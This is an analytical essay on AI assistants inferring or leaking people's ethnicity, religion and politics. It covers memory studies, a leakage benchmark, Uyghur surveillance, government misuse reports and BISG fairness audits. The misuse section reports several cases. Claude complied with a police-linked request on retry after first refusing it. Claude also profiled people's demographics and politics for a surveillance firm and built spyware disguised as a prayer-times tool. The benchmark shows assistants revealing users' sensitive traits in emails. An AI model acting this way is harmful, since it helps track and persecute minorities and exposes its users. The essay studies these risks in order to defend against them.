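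According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive information such as race or religion unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues nevertheless found special category data, which EU law protects more strictly, in 7% of the memories and for 54% of participants. Most of it concerned health, and they give no separate figure for religion or politics. The 7% is approximate because GPT-4o classified the memories and agreed with human checkers only 74% of the time.

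Most memories were faithful to the conversation. GPT-4o compared them with the user's full history and classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing something the user had said, and 9% as having weak support or none. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved the claim that the user liked Nirvana, which is a reasonable guess and harmless by itself.

But banning an assistant from storing the words "Democrat" and "Republican" wouldn't stop its memory from revealing a user's politics. A list of someone's favourite bands, car, job and worries brings together the weak clues that the models in the March study used. The ban is still worth having, because a saved label is easier to misuse than a set of clues and harder for the user to live down if it's wrong.

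Dash and colleagues also trained models to reword a user's question before ChatGPT sees it. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?", which gets much the same advice without linking the habit to the user. They report that more than 94% of the reworded questions avoided such a link. Rewording would also work for many questions about faith or voting, but not when the user wants personal advice.

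Yildirim (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You*, reports that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's memory in June 2026 to keep a continually updated profile of the user's preferences, goals and circumstances. Users can read a summary, but OpenAI acknowledges that it may leave out things the system knows or uses. The company also says it can use memories to choose adverts for users who have personalised advertising switched on, without showing the memories to advertisers. The incomplete summary is a weakness because users can't correct a wrong guess about their politics if they can't see it.

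### Messages that give the user away

An assistant that writes emails for its user can reveal the user's traits to other people without naming them. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ten invented users. Each had a memory of everyday facts, plus three records pointing to one sensitive trait. The ten traits included Judaism, Islam, several health conditions and money trouble, but not politics. The assistant had to answer a routine message, for example about a conference hotel or a company dinner.

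Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read only the reply and guessed private facts about the user. Huang and colleagues counted only cases where the task could be done without the sensitive records. They sampled five replies per case and counted a leak if any of them gave the trait away. They then subtracted the rate at which Luna named the trait when the memory contained no sign of it. The table shows how often a reply named the trait outright and how often Luna's first guess was right. The privacy prompt was an instruction to the assistant not to overshare.

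| Model | Named, ordinary prompt | Guessed, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy prompt | Guessed, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The privacy prompt almost stopped most of the models from naming the trait, but it was much less effective at stopping them from giving clues to it. For example, a reply might ask for no pork in the shared dishes, or say that the user had to be back before sundown on Friday. Making GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer hardly helped. Removing the trait's name from the stored records hardly helped either, and the guesser was still right 20.6% of the time under the privacy prompt.

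A single email would give the user away less often than these figures suggest, because one bad reply out of five was enough to count as a leak. The guesser was also looking for private facts, which most hotel clerks don't do. But an assistant may write to the same colleague every week, and the clues would then add up as they do on Reddit.

Huang and colleagues suggest filtering out irrelevant memories before the model drafts a reply, or having a second model remove revealing details afterwards. They also think the assistant should ask the user before sending anything that could expose a sensitive trait. That seems right for religion, because some people would be glad to have a kosher meal arranged and others would rather their employer didn't know. Often the assistant can leave out the reason. If a user can't come on Saturday because she is canvassing for a political party, the assistant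 only needs to say she's busy.

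## The surveillance of Uyghurs in China

The opening example of a police force that wants to know who on a list belongs to a minority has close counterparts in China. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people who live mainly in Xinjiang, in the north-west. Since late 2016 the Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims there. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019, cites credible estimates of up to one million people in "political education" camps, in a region with 13 million Turkic Muslims.

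Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity, so the police rarely have to infer it. They need to mainly when they don't have the card and have only, for example, a face on camera or a post by someone living abroad.

### The police app in Xinjiang

Human Rights Watch studied the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combines data about Xinjiang's residents and flags people for officials to investigate. The organisation obtained the system's phone app in early 2018, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. Officials used the app to enter personal details, report suspicious behaviour and receive orders to investigate the people flagged. The details included the colour of a person's car and their height to the centimetre, all linked to their national identity number.

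The app prompted officials to treat many ordinary behaviours as suspicious, including avoiding one's own front door, using any of 51 network tools (such as WhatsApp) and having a relative with a new phone number. The system also flagged people who used more electricity than "normal". A few of the behaviours were religious, such as donating to a mosque or preaching the Quran without permission. Human Rights Watch found that most of the others had nothing to do with ethnicity or religion, and that the system seemed to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang.

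The app is therefore poor evidence that software was inferring anyone's ethnicity. It shows how a government can persecute a group with rules that mostly don't mention the group, by applying them in the region where its members live and letting officials decide whom to detain.

The researchers had no password for the app, so they never saw its live data, and their copy dated from November 2017. They could establish what the app prompted officials to look for, but not how often a particular flag led to someone being sent to a camp. The state-owned military contractor behind the app had not answered their letter by publication.

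### Cameras that look for Uyghurs

The New York Times reported in April 2019 that police in the rest of China, where Uyghurs are a very small minority, were using face recognition to pick them out. According to a summary of the findings by Hong Kong Free Press (2019), police were using the technology in wealthy eastern cities such as Hangzhou and Wenzhou. The software marked people who looked Uyghur and made their records searchable. One city in central China ran this check 500,000 times in a month.

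Police demand for the technology was also growing. The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* (2019), another summary of the same investigation, reports that almost two dozen police departments had sought it since 2018. Police in Shaanxi province wanted a camera system that could recognise "Uyghur/non-Uyghur attributes".

The 500,000 figure is a count of scans, and one commuter could account for dozens of them. It isn't a count of the Uyghurs police found, and it doesn't show what police did next. The purchasing documents are good evidence of what police wanted, but a department can ask for a function that doesn't work.

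More evidence came from IPVM, a publication about the video surveillance industry. The Atlantic's *The Tech Site That Took On China's Surveillance State* (2023) describes it as a niche trade outlet that had begun to produce major scoops. In December 2020, IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) described a confidential test report that its staff had found on Huawei's European website. Huawei, a Chinese technology company, had tested face-recognition software from Megvii, another Chinese company, on Huawei servers and cameras in or before January 2018. The software "passed" on a list of basic functions that included a "Uyghur alert", and it also passed a test of whether it could determine a person's ethnicity.

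Huawei told IPVM that this was "simply a test" with no real-world application. It later said that it doesn't develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii said it didn't design its products to target or label ethnic groups, but wouldn't discuss the document on the record. China's Foreign Ministry called the story "purely slander" and said that the country's use of face recognition didn't target any ethnic group.

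The ministry's denial is hard to reconcile with a test report that lists a Uyghur alert by name. Huawei's narrower claim that nobody used this set-up may be true, since the report doesn't mention any deployment. But the evidence of Uyghur detection extends beyond this set-up. IPVM says it has identified a dozen police departments that use Uyghur detection, and that China's three largest makers of security cameras all offer it.

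Later that month IPVM reported that Alibaba's cloud computing business had offered a similar feature. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2020), Alibaba said that it was "dismayed to learn" of this, that no customer had deployed the feature, and that it had removed ethnic tags from its products. IPVM replied that there was no evidence that Alibaba had only been testing the feature. Radio Free Asia's *Alibaba Cloud Services Offered Racial Profiling of Uyghurs to Commercial Clients* covers a third company, Kingsoft, which offered a face-detection service to sort people into "Uyghur, non-Uyghur". Kingsoft withdrew it and said in its defence that the product couldn't actually identify Uyghurs.

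### Why errors don't protect people

If Kingsoft was right, its product was useless for finding Uyghurs. But it could still have labelled people as Uyghur, and police who believed the labels would have stopped the wrong people.

As with the list of 10,000 names, even good software would mostly flag non-Uyghurs in a city with few Uyghurs. If one scan in a thousand is of a Uyghur, and the software flags 90% of Uyghurs and 1% of everyone else, 500,000 scans would produce 450 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones.

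That would be a terrible result for a medical test, but the police might not mind. An officer can stop everyone the software flags and check their identity cards, which show their ethnicity. Most of the people stopped lose a few minutes and perhaps get a fright. The false alerts don't protect the Uyghurs among them, and they subject thousands of other people to a police check.

The software would also miss 10% of Uyghurs at any one camera, but they couldn't rely on it. If each camera's misses were independent, two cameras would both miss the same person only 1% of the time. (The real figure would probably be higher, since a face that fools the software once may well fool it again.)

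A wrong flag can be much harder to clear up in Xinjiang, because no card proves that someone had an innocent reason for using more electricity. A man flagged because he bought a heater also has nobody independent to complain to. Human Rights Watch reports that police interrogate detainees without basic procedural protections, that detainees have no right to a lawyer, and that some suffer torture.

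With more accurate software, police would stop fewer people by mistake, but they would also find more of the people they are looking for, who shouldn't be suspects at all. Adding a warning about accuracy therefore doesn't make it acceptable for an assistant to fulfill this kind of request.

### The Dutch population registers

A list of a group's members can be dangerous even when every entry is correct and the people who compiled it meant no harm. Before the Second World War, Dutch towns kept registers for everyday administration that recorded each resident's religion, along with details such as their address and family. Germany invaded in May 1940, and in January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register with the authorities, who could check the forms against the records they already had.

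*The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), by the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson, examines how governments have used population data against minorities, including the use of population registers against Jews in the Netherlands during the Holocaust. Roughly three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands were killed, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. The registers don't explain the whole difference, because the three countries also differed in how the Germans governed them, how far local police cooperated and how easily people could escape. But good records made it harder to hide. In March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry but destroyed only part of it.

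The clerks who recorded people's religion before the war couldn't have known who would later read it. Someone who asks an assistant for a similar list may not know either. Suppose a charity in Germany wants help organising its files on Uyghur refugees. Its purpose is good, but the files would be just as useful to a hacker working for the Chinese government. The assistant should help, and it can suggest recording each person's language instead of their ethnicity if the charity only needs to book interpreters. Language reveals nearly as much, so the charity should also limit who can see it and delete it when it is no longer needed.

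### What officials have asked assistants to do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published reports on accounts they banned for helping governments watch people. The companies can see what a user typed and what the model answered, but usually not what happened afterwards. They also choose which cases to publish, so the reports can't show how common requests for this kind of help are.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes the request closest to the police list. A user probably connected to a Chinese government body asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when people in this category travelled. The proposal didn't define "Uyghur-related" or "high-risk". OpenAI says the user asked only for a general proposal, not for help building the system. It couldn't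 confirm what technology the user had in mind or whether any agency had used such a tool, and it doesn't specify how much of the text ChatGPT wrote.

This user didn't ask ChatGPT to guess anyone's ethnicity. The police records would presumably supply it, or the police would decide who counted as Uyghur-related. A rule that only forbids inferring ethnicity would have allowed the request, even though its purpose was clear from the title.

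OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts that probably originated in China. Their users had ChatGPT write sales pitches for a tool that would monitor social media for calls to attend human rights demonstrations and pass what it found to the Chinese authorities. One user also had ChatGPT debug code that seemed to belong to the tool. Others asked it to translate and analyse screenshots, some of which announced protests for Uyghur rights in Western cities. OpenAI saw no sign that its own models powered the tool. The code mostly referred to a small open model from Meta, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had deployed it.

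OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) mentions a case from June 2026 in which users asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" information posted by "key persons" and send out warnings. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. The advice was probably of little use to anyone with a technical background. Still, a surveillance system has to store its data, and the users had explained what the system was for, so ChatGPT should have declined the whole request.

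Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes more serious cases, in which Claude did much of the work. In one, a user working in Chinese targeted Uyghurs in Syria, mainly Uyghur units that China regards as terrorist groups and that had recently joined the new Syrian army. The user collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels without Claude's help, then had Claude turn them into profiles of people who might be open to pressure or recruitment. Claude also drafted messages to possible informants in Syrian Arabic, which the user didn't speak, and translated the replies as they arrived.

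Many governments spy on armed groups they consider hostile, and that alone isn't ethnic persecution. But this user also had Claude locate Uyghur businesses in Syria and planned a campaign against journalists in the Uyghur diaspora. Claude refused several requests, including some for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an officer.

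In another case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a user linked to China's police, but complied when the user tried again. The resulting guidance named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring of their movements and contacts. A local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings, some of which described Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism. The bureau also asked Claude for details of venues for Uyghur cultural events in Turkey.

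One of Anthropic's cases involved attribute inference in the strict sense, though not in China. A company that appears to sell surveillance services gave Claude social media posts by people in Iran and the Persian Gulf, about 25 at a time. Claude inferred each writer's likely location, demographic group and political leanings, and rated its confidence in each inference. Anthropic banned the account while the project was still a pilot, and found no evidence that the company had used the later stages of its system against real people.

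### What an assistant adds

A government that issues identity cards listing ethnicity gains almost nothing by asking an assistant which of its citizens are Uyghur, because the assistant's guesses would be less accurate than the government's own records.

Unlike ethnicity, political and religious views are not recorded on identity cards, so officials have to infer them from what people write and do. Reading all of it used to take a large staff. Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

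The number of analysts a government can afford has always limited how many people it can watch closely. Making files easier to compile does the most harm to people who weren't previously worth an analyst's time, such as a shopkeeper who once shared a video of a protest, because famous dissidents would have had a file anyway.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). That fits the Chinese cases, where the targets are groups the government has pursued for years. But cheaper surveillance can still let the government monitor more people in those groups.

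An assistant may be even more useful to Chinese police for surveillance abroad. They can't stop a Uyghur woman in Istanbul and ask for her identity card, and she may use a false name online because she is afraid for relatives at home. To find her, they might have to combine what she writes with the groups she joins and the people she knows, in several languages. The Syrian case shows that one person who doesn't know the relevant language can now attempt this.

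Software is the other large contribution. In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Claude designed and wrote software but didn't analyse the data. Models on the service's own computers could do that. Anthropic closed the consultant's account, but this didn't affect the finished system.

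Refusals have similar limits. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help. The user also claimed that police teams in one province had tried Chinese open models, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this. Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them.

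As with labelling names, a refusal is more likely to delay a government than to stop it. But when a request is as plain as the one for a Uyghur travel warning system, refusing does almost no harm to honest users, because hardly anyone has a good reason to want a proposal for one.

Requests are harder to judge when they cover only a small part of the work. Claude refused explicit profiling requests from the Iranian security units in Anthropic's report, but it often agreed to write the software they needed. One unit had it build a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times tool and collected people's identities from social networks. An assistant will miss requests like this if it checks only whether it is being asked to label someone. It should also consider what the finished program will do, and decline if the program's main use is to identify or track people because of their ethnicity,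 faith or politics.

A person who uploads a poster for a Uyghur rights march and asks for a translation may be a police officer, but is far more likely to be a student, a reporter or someone who wants to attend, so the assistant should translate it. If the same account uploads fifty such posters and then asks for a report to an embassy, the assistant should stop helping. If the user spreads the work over many conversations, the assistant may never see the pattern. Only the developer, which can look across accounts, has much chance of noticing it.

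## Checking lenders and platforms for discrimination

Inferred ethnicities can help police find members of a minority, but they can also show that a lender has been charging that minority more. American lenders often have no other way to check. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination by race, religion, national origin and several other traits, and the regulation that implements it generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about these traits, except mainly for mortgages. Not asking helps to keep race out of lending decisions, but it also leaves lenders without the records that would reveal discrimination. Anyone who wants to compare Black and White applicants for car loans therefore has to estimate each applicant's race.

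### The Ally case

In December 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, and the Justice Department announced a settlement with Ally, one of the largest American car lenders. Ally set an interest rate based on each borrower's risk, then let car dealers add a markup and gave them a share of the extra revenue. The agencies concluded that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers had paid higher markups than similar White borrowers. Ally had to pay $80 million in damages and an $18 million penalty.

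Nobody had recorded the borrowers' race, so the CFPB used BISG to estimate it from surnames and addresses. *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part II* (2016), a hostile account of the case by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, gives the settlement's figures. Average markups exceeded those for White borrowers by 0.29 percentage points for Black borrowers, 0.20 for Hispanic borrowers and 0.22 for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers. The difference cost them roughly $200 to $300 each over the life of the loan. Ally didn't admit the allegations, and no court tested them.

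The Republican staff objected that the CFPB hadn't compared borrowers with similar credit who used the same dealer at around the same time. This is a serious objection to any audit, but it would apply even if every borrower had stated their race, so it isn't specific to BISG.

Their criticism of the payments is more relevant here. An estimate that a group paid too much doesn't show who should get a cheque. CFPB staff considered paying people in proportion to their probability of belonging to a minority, so that someone with a 40% probability who had paid $200 too much would get $80. They also considered paying everyone above a cut-off. To pay as many people as they estimated had been harmed, they would have needed a cut-off of about 30% to 40%, and many of the cheques would have gone to White borrowers.

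The agencies ended up asking the borrowers. According to American Banker's *House Republicans Demand CFPB, DOJ Halt Payouts from Ally's Settlement*, people with a high probability of belonging to a minority would get a cheque unless they opted out, while those with a lower probability would have to opt in. Republicans complained that the opt-in form didn't require an oath. The settlement administrator eventually identified about 301,000 borrowers and co-borrowers on 235,000 loans, according to CFPB's *Harmed Ally borrowers have been sent $80 million in damages*.

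Some White borrowers may have received money they weren't owed, which is a much smaller harm than a wrong label on a police list. Still, letting borrowers state their own race or ethnicity was better than relying on BISG alone. An assistant helping with a similar scheme could draft the letter asking them to do so.

### Estimating a gap without labels

Measuring the gap didn't require decisions about individuals, as the payments did. In *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), the CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applicants whose ethnicity it knew, 11,073 of whom had reported being Hispanic. Adding up everyone's probability of being Hispanic gave 11,516, or 4% too many. Counting only people with a probability of at least 80% gave 8,314, or 25% too few, and 1,084 of those people weren't Hispanic.

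The CFPB said that it used the probabilities directly in its analyses, although *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) points out that it didn't publish how it turned them into estimates of disparity. One way is a weighted average, which Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, proposed for approval rates:

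estimated approval rate for group g = Σ pᵢ(g)·yᵢ / Σ pᵢ(g)

Here pᵢ(g) is the probability that applicant i belongs to group g, and yᵢ is 1 if the lender approved the application and 0 if it didn't. An applicant with a 70% chance of being White and a 30% chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a White applicant and 0.3 of a Black one.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from a rich neighbourhood, 70 of them White and 30 Black, and 100 from a poor neighbourhood, 30 of them White and 70 Black. The auditor knows these proportions but not any individual's race. If the lender approves everyone from the rich neighbourhood and nobody from the poor one, it approves 70% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants, a gap of 40 points. Weighting gets this exactly right:

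White: (100 × 0.7 × 1 + 100 × 0.3 × 0) / (70 + 30) = 70%

Black: (100 × 0.3 × 1 + 100 × 0.7 × 0) / (30 + 70) = 30%

An auditor who gave each applicant the more likely label would classify everyone in the rich neighbourhood as White and everyone in the poor one as Black, and would report a gap of 100 points.

Weighting can also give wrong results if the lender treats people in the same neighbourhood differently by race. The table adds two such lenders. In the rich neighbourhood, each approves 80% of the group it favours and 70% of the other group. In the poor neighbourhood, the rates are 30% and 20%.

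| Lender's policy | True gap | Gap from weighting | Gap from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores race, goes by neighbourhood | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Favours Black applicants over their White neighbours | 10 | 18.4 | 46 |
| Favours White applicants over their Black neighbours | 30 | 21.6 | 54 |

Weighting gives everyone in a neighbourhood the same probabilities, so it credits Black applicants with some of their White neighbours' approvals. Chen and colleagues prove that the error for each group is

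weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(membership, approval | evidence)] / P(membership)

The covariance measures whether members of a group do better than other people for whom the auditor has the same evidence, in this case their neighbours. For the lender that favours White applicants, it is 0.021 for White applicants and −0.021 for Black applicants. Each group makes up half the applicants, so the estimated White rate is 4.2 points too low, the estimated Black rate is 4.2 points too high, and the estimated gap is 8.4 points too small.

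Weighting therefore understates the gap when a lender treats Black applicants worse than their White neighbours. Many audits are meant to detect this kind of discrimination, and a small weighted gap doesn't rule it out.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million real mortgage applications, using only the applicants' neighbourhoods to estimate race. Labels overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off for a label from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

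The CFPB had warned that labels could make gaps look smaller, as they did for party registration in North Carolina. Random errors usually have that effect, but in lending the errors aren't random. A Black applicant the method labels White probably lives in a richer area and is more likely to get the loan, so moving her to the White group widens the gap.

Weighting assumes that race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same name and address. A newer method called BIRDiE instead assumes that, among people of the same race who live in the same place, names are unrelated to the outcome. Chasalow and colleagues consider this assumption more believable in many cases. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) reports that BIRDiE cut the bias in an estimate of racial differences by about 80% in a test on North Carolina voters. BIRDiE could still mislead an auditor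 if loan officers react to names, for example by turning down a Black applicant called DeShawn and approving a similar Black applicant called Scott.

All these methods need calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of being Black are Black. The percentages a language model writes beside names may not be calibrated. For an American audit, an assistant should use BISG instead of making up its own percentages.

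### Meta's advertisements and Airbnb's bookings

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses estimates of race while advertisements are still running. Researchers had shown that its software could deliver an advertisement disproportionately to some racial groups even when the advertiser hadn't asked for that. In a June 2022 settlement (Justice Department, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*), Meta agreed to build a system to reduce such differences in housing advertisements. It also paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty. Austin (2023), then a Meta vice president, wrote in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the company later extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit.

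The system compares the people who see an advertisement with those who could have seen it. Suppose the eligible audience is 60% White, 20% Black, 15% Hispanic and 5% other, but the actual audience is 70%, 12%, 13% and 5%. The differences add up to 20 points. Half of that, 10%, is the share of viewings that would have to go to someone from another group for the audiences to match. Meta's software then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular viewers to reduce that share.

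Meta estimates each user's race with BISG and assigns a label when one group's probability exceeds 50%, according to *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first report by Guidehouse, the system's outside reviewer. Meta then adds random noise to the group totals, a technique called differential privacy. Without the noise, someone could work out a person's label by comparing the totals before and after that person joined the audience. The software that adjusts the bids receives the noisy result and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's estimated race. The summary may still contain clues to race, since the software has to learn which viewers would change the balance. Guidehouse sees only totals for each advertisement.

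These protections make the system harder to check. When Guidehouse tested the system on invented data, the noise cut the share of advertisements that appeared to be within 5% of their target from 54.2% to 32.9%, because random errors make well-matched audiences look mismatched. Guidehouse also had to rely on the totals Meta supplied.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system from outside by buying pairs of identical advertisements and having Meta's system adjust only one of each pair. The adjustments brought the audiences closer to their targets, but the adjusted advertisements reached fewer people for the same money. The settlement also counts viewings instead of people, so Meta could improve its score by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few Black users. Imana and colleagues got better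 results by splitting an advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost. They did all this without access to Meta's data on individuals.

Airbnb had to measure guests' perceived race, because its hosts see a guest's first name and often a photograph, and any discrimination depends on what race they take the guest to be. In 2020 the company started Project Lighthouse with Color Of Change, a civil rights group. An outside contractor judged guests' perceived race from their photographs and first names, without seeing their booking records. Airbnb's analysts then studied bookings and perceived race in a table without names or photographs. Each guest's row matched several others, and each matching set included more than one perceived race, so finding someone's set wouldn't reveal how the contractor had labelled them.

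In 2022 Airbnb reported that guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as White. Finding this 2.7-point gap required labelling photographs of individuals by perceived race, a task OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse.

Airbnb protected its guests by dividing the information between two organisations. But an assistant doing the contractor's job would see thousands of faces and a request to sort them by race. It would have no evidence that the results were for an audit, and the police could send the same request. It is safer for an assistant to help design a system like Airbnb's than to label the faces itself.

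### Research on groups

Researchers use similar methods to study how well minorities are represented in politics, and they may not need photographs to do so. Given the names and cities of local officials, Gemini was 90.4% accurate, slightly better than the 88.8% that Dasanaike reports for an earlier method combining names with photographs. An assistant can suggest that researchers leave photographs out.

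A health insurer that uses BISG and finds a gap in, say, diabetes checks can offer reminders to every patient who has missed one. It doesn't need to put a guess about race in anyone's medical record.

The US tax authority doesn't record race either. When researchers applied BIRDiE to its data, they found that Black and Hispanic taxpayers were far less likely than White and Asian taxpayers to claim the mortgage interest deduction. Differences in home ownership alone didn't explain the gap.

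Information that makes inference more accurate can also bias a study. Dasanaike raised Gemini's accuracy at inferring the race of 300 Florida voters from 84.7% to 86.7% by including each voter's party registration in the prompt. But if a researcher used those labels to study how race relates to party, the results would partly reflect the link between race and party that Gemini used to infer race. An assistant should ask what the user wants to measure before deciding which information to use.

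Experts have also used estimates of race as evidence in voting-rights cases. Ballots are secret and most states don't record voters' race, so they have to estimate whether racial groups prefer different candidates. Such evidence mattered under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which courts had long read as banning some electoral maps that weakened minority voters' power, even if nobody intended that.

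In April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against a Louisiana map with a second mostly Black congressional district. It held that the Voting Rights Act hadn't required the extra district and so couldn't justify the state's use of race in drawing the map (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Louisiana v. Callais*, 2026). Section 2 is still law, but NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) reports that the decision "all but guts" the Act. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* argues that Section 2 now covers only deliberate discrimination. If so, evidence that voters divide by race will count for much less unless it helps to prove intent, though historians and political scientists will still want the estimates.

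### The retreat from disparate-impact rules

The US government has also moved away from judging lenders by the effects of their policies. A policy has a disparate impact if it applies to everyone but harms one group more without adequate justification. Ally's markup policy is an example, since it didn't mention race. In April 2025 an executive order required federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed it from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The removed wording dated from 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026).

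The change took effect on July 21. The CFPB would now have little basis for bringing the Ally case on the same grounds, so it has less reason to ask lenders for such audits. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the law.

Lenders still have reasons to check themselves for discrimination. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal. The CFPB acknowledges that its rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act or state laws on disparate impact, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules. Lawsuits are likely and could take years, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. Court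 oversight of Meta's system was due to end in June 2026.

As a result, federal regulators will probably demand fewer audits, and more of the remaining work will fall to states, companies, researchers and campaign groups. An assistant therefore can't treat a regulator's involvement as the normal sign of an honest audit. It also shouldn't refuse to help a bank check for unfair lending just because the CFPB has stopped asking banks to do so.

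### What an assistant can ask for

Suppose a bank asks for the likely ethnicity of 10,000 loan applicants. The assistant can first ask what outcome the bank wants to compare, such as approvals or interest rates, and whether any applicants have already stated their race. It can then write a program that runs BISG on the bank's own computers, so the names never reach the assistant's developer. The program could calculate the probabilities, attach them to the loan decisions, remove the names and addresses, report the results for each group and delete the rest. It should also compare applicants with similar incomes and credit histories, because a raw gap between groups doesn't show what caused it.

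Using probabilities makes the results more accurate but gives some applicants very little privacy. In the CFPB's test, BISG gave 6,526 people at least a 90% probability of being Hispanic, and 90% of them had reported being Hispanic. For these people the probability is almost as revealing as a label, so the bank should delete it after the audit.

Group results can expose individuals too. If a branch had only one Asian applicant, its approval rate for Asian applicants reveals whether that person was approved. The program should leave out very small groups or combine them.

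For academic work, the assistant can ask whether an ethics board has reviewed the project. A board can find out who will store the file and check later that they deleted it, which an assistant can't do. But a tenants' group investigating a landlord may have no board to ask, so the assistant shouldn't automatically refuse because there was no review.

The assistant can't verify the user's answers. A police officer could claim to be studying discrimination, and an honest bank could keep the file and use it for marketing next year. If the assistant offers a program that reports only totals, the user's response gives some evidence of what they want. An auditor can usually accept the program. Someone who insists on a label beside every name either wants a list or needs to contact people, as the agencies did in the Ally case. The assistant can offer users who need to contact people a letter asking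 recipients to identify themselves.

Anyone who can edit the program can make it save the labels. That matters more when checking for discrimination by religious sect in Lebanon than by race in the United States, where the user could have run BISG anyway. Before writing the program for a Lebanese bank, the assistant should ask for evidence that someone outside the bank will control the file.

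## A question about one person's ethnicity or faith

Many people who ask an assistant about someone's background are curious about a single person or a name. One user asks where the surname Haddad comes from. Another asks whether a senator is Catholic, and the senator has often said that she is. A third asks whether a new neighbour, Mrs Haddad, who wears a headscarf, is Muslim. A fourth, a manager, pastes in a job application and asks whether the applicant is likely to be conservative.

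### Group facts, public statements and guesses

The origin of the name Haddad, and the fact that both Christians and Muslims have it, are facts about the name rather than about Mrs Haddad. An assistant can share them with anyone who asks, even a user who obviously has somebody in mind, since the user could find them in a dictionary of surnames.

If a senator has told voters her religion, the assistant only has to repeat what she said, and it shouldn't go further. If she has said only that her parents were Catholic, the assistant shouldn't present that as her own faith. If the claim comes from a rival's campaign, the answer should say so. If she has never discussed religion, a guess based on her Italian surname is no better than the same guess about a private citizen.

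The other two users want guesses about private people. Mrs Haddad hasn't told the man next door what she believes. He would probably be right if he guessed that she is Muslim, because a headscarf and an Arabic surname together are better evidence than either alone. A guess about the applicant's politics would be much less reliable. If error were the only objection to guessing, the assistant could tell the neighbour "probably" and refuse to answer the manager, but some philosophers and lawyers think even a correct guess can be objectionable.

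### How a correct guess could wrong someone

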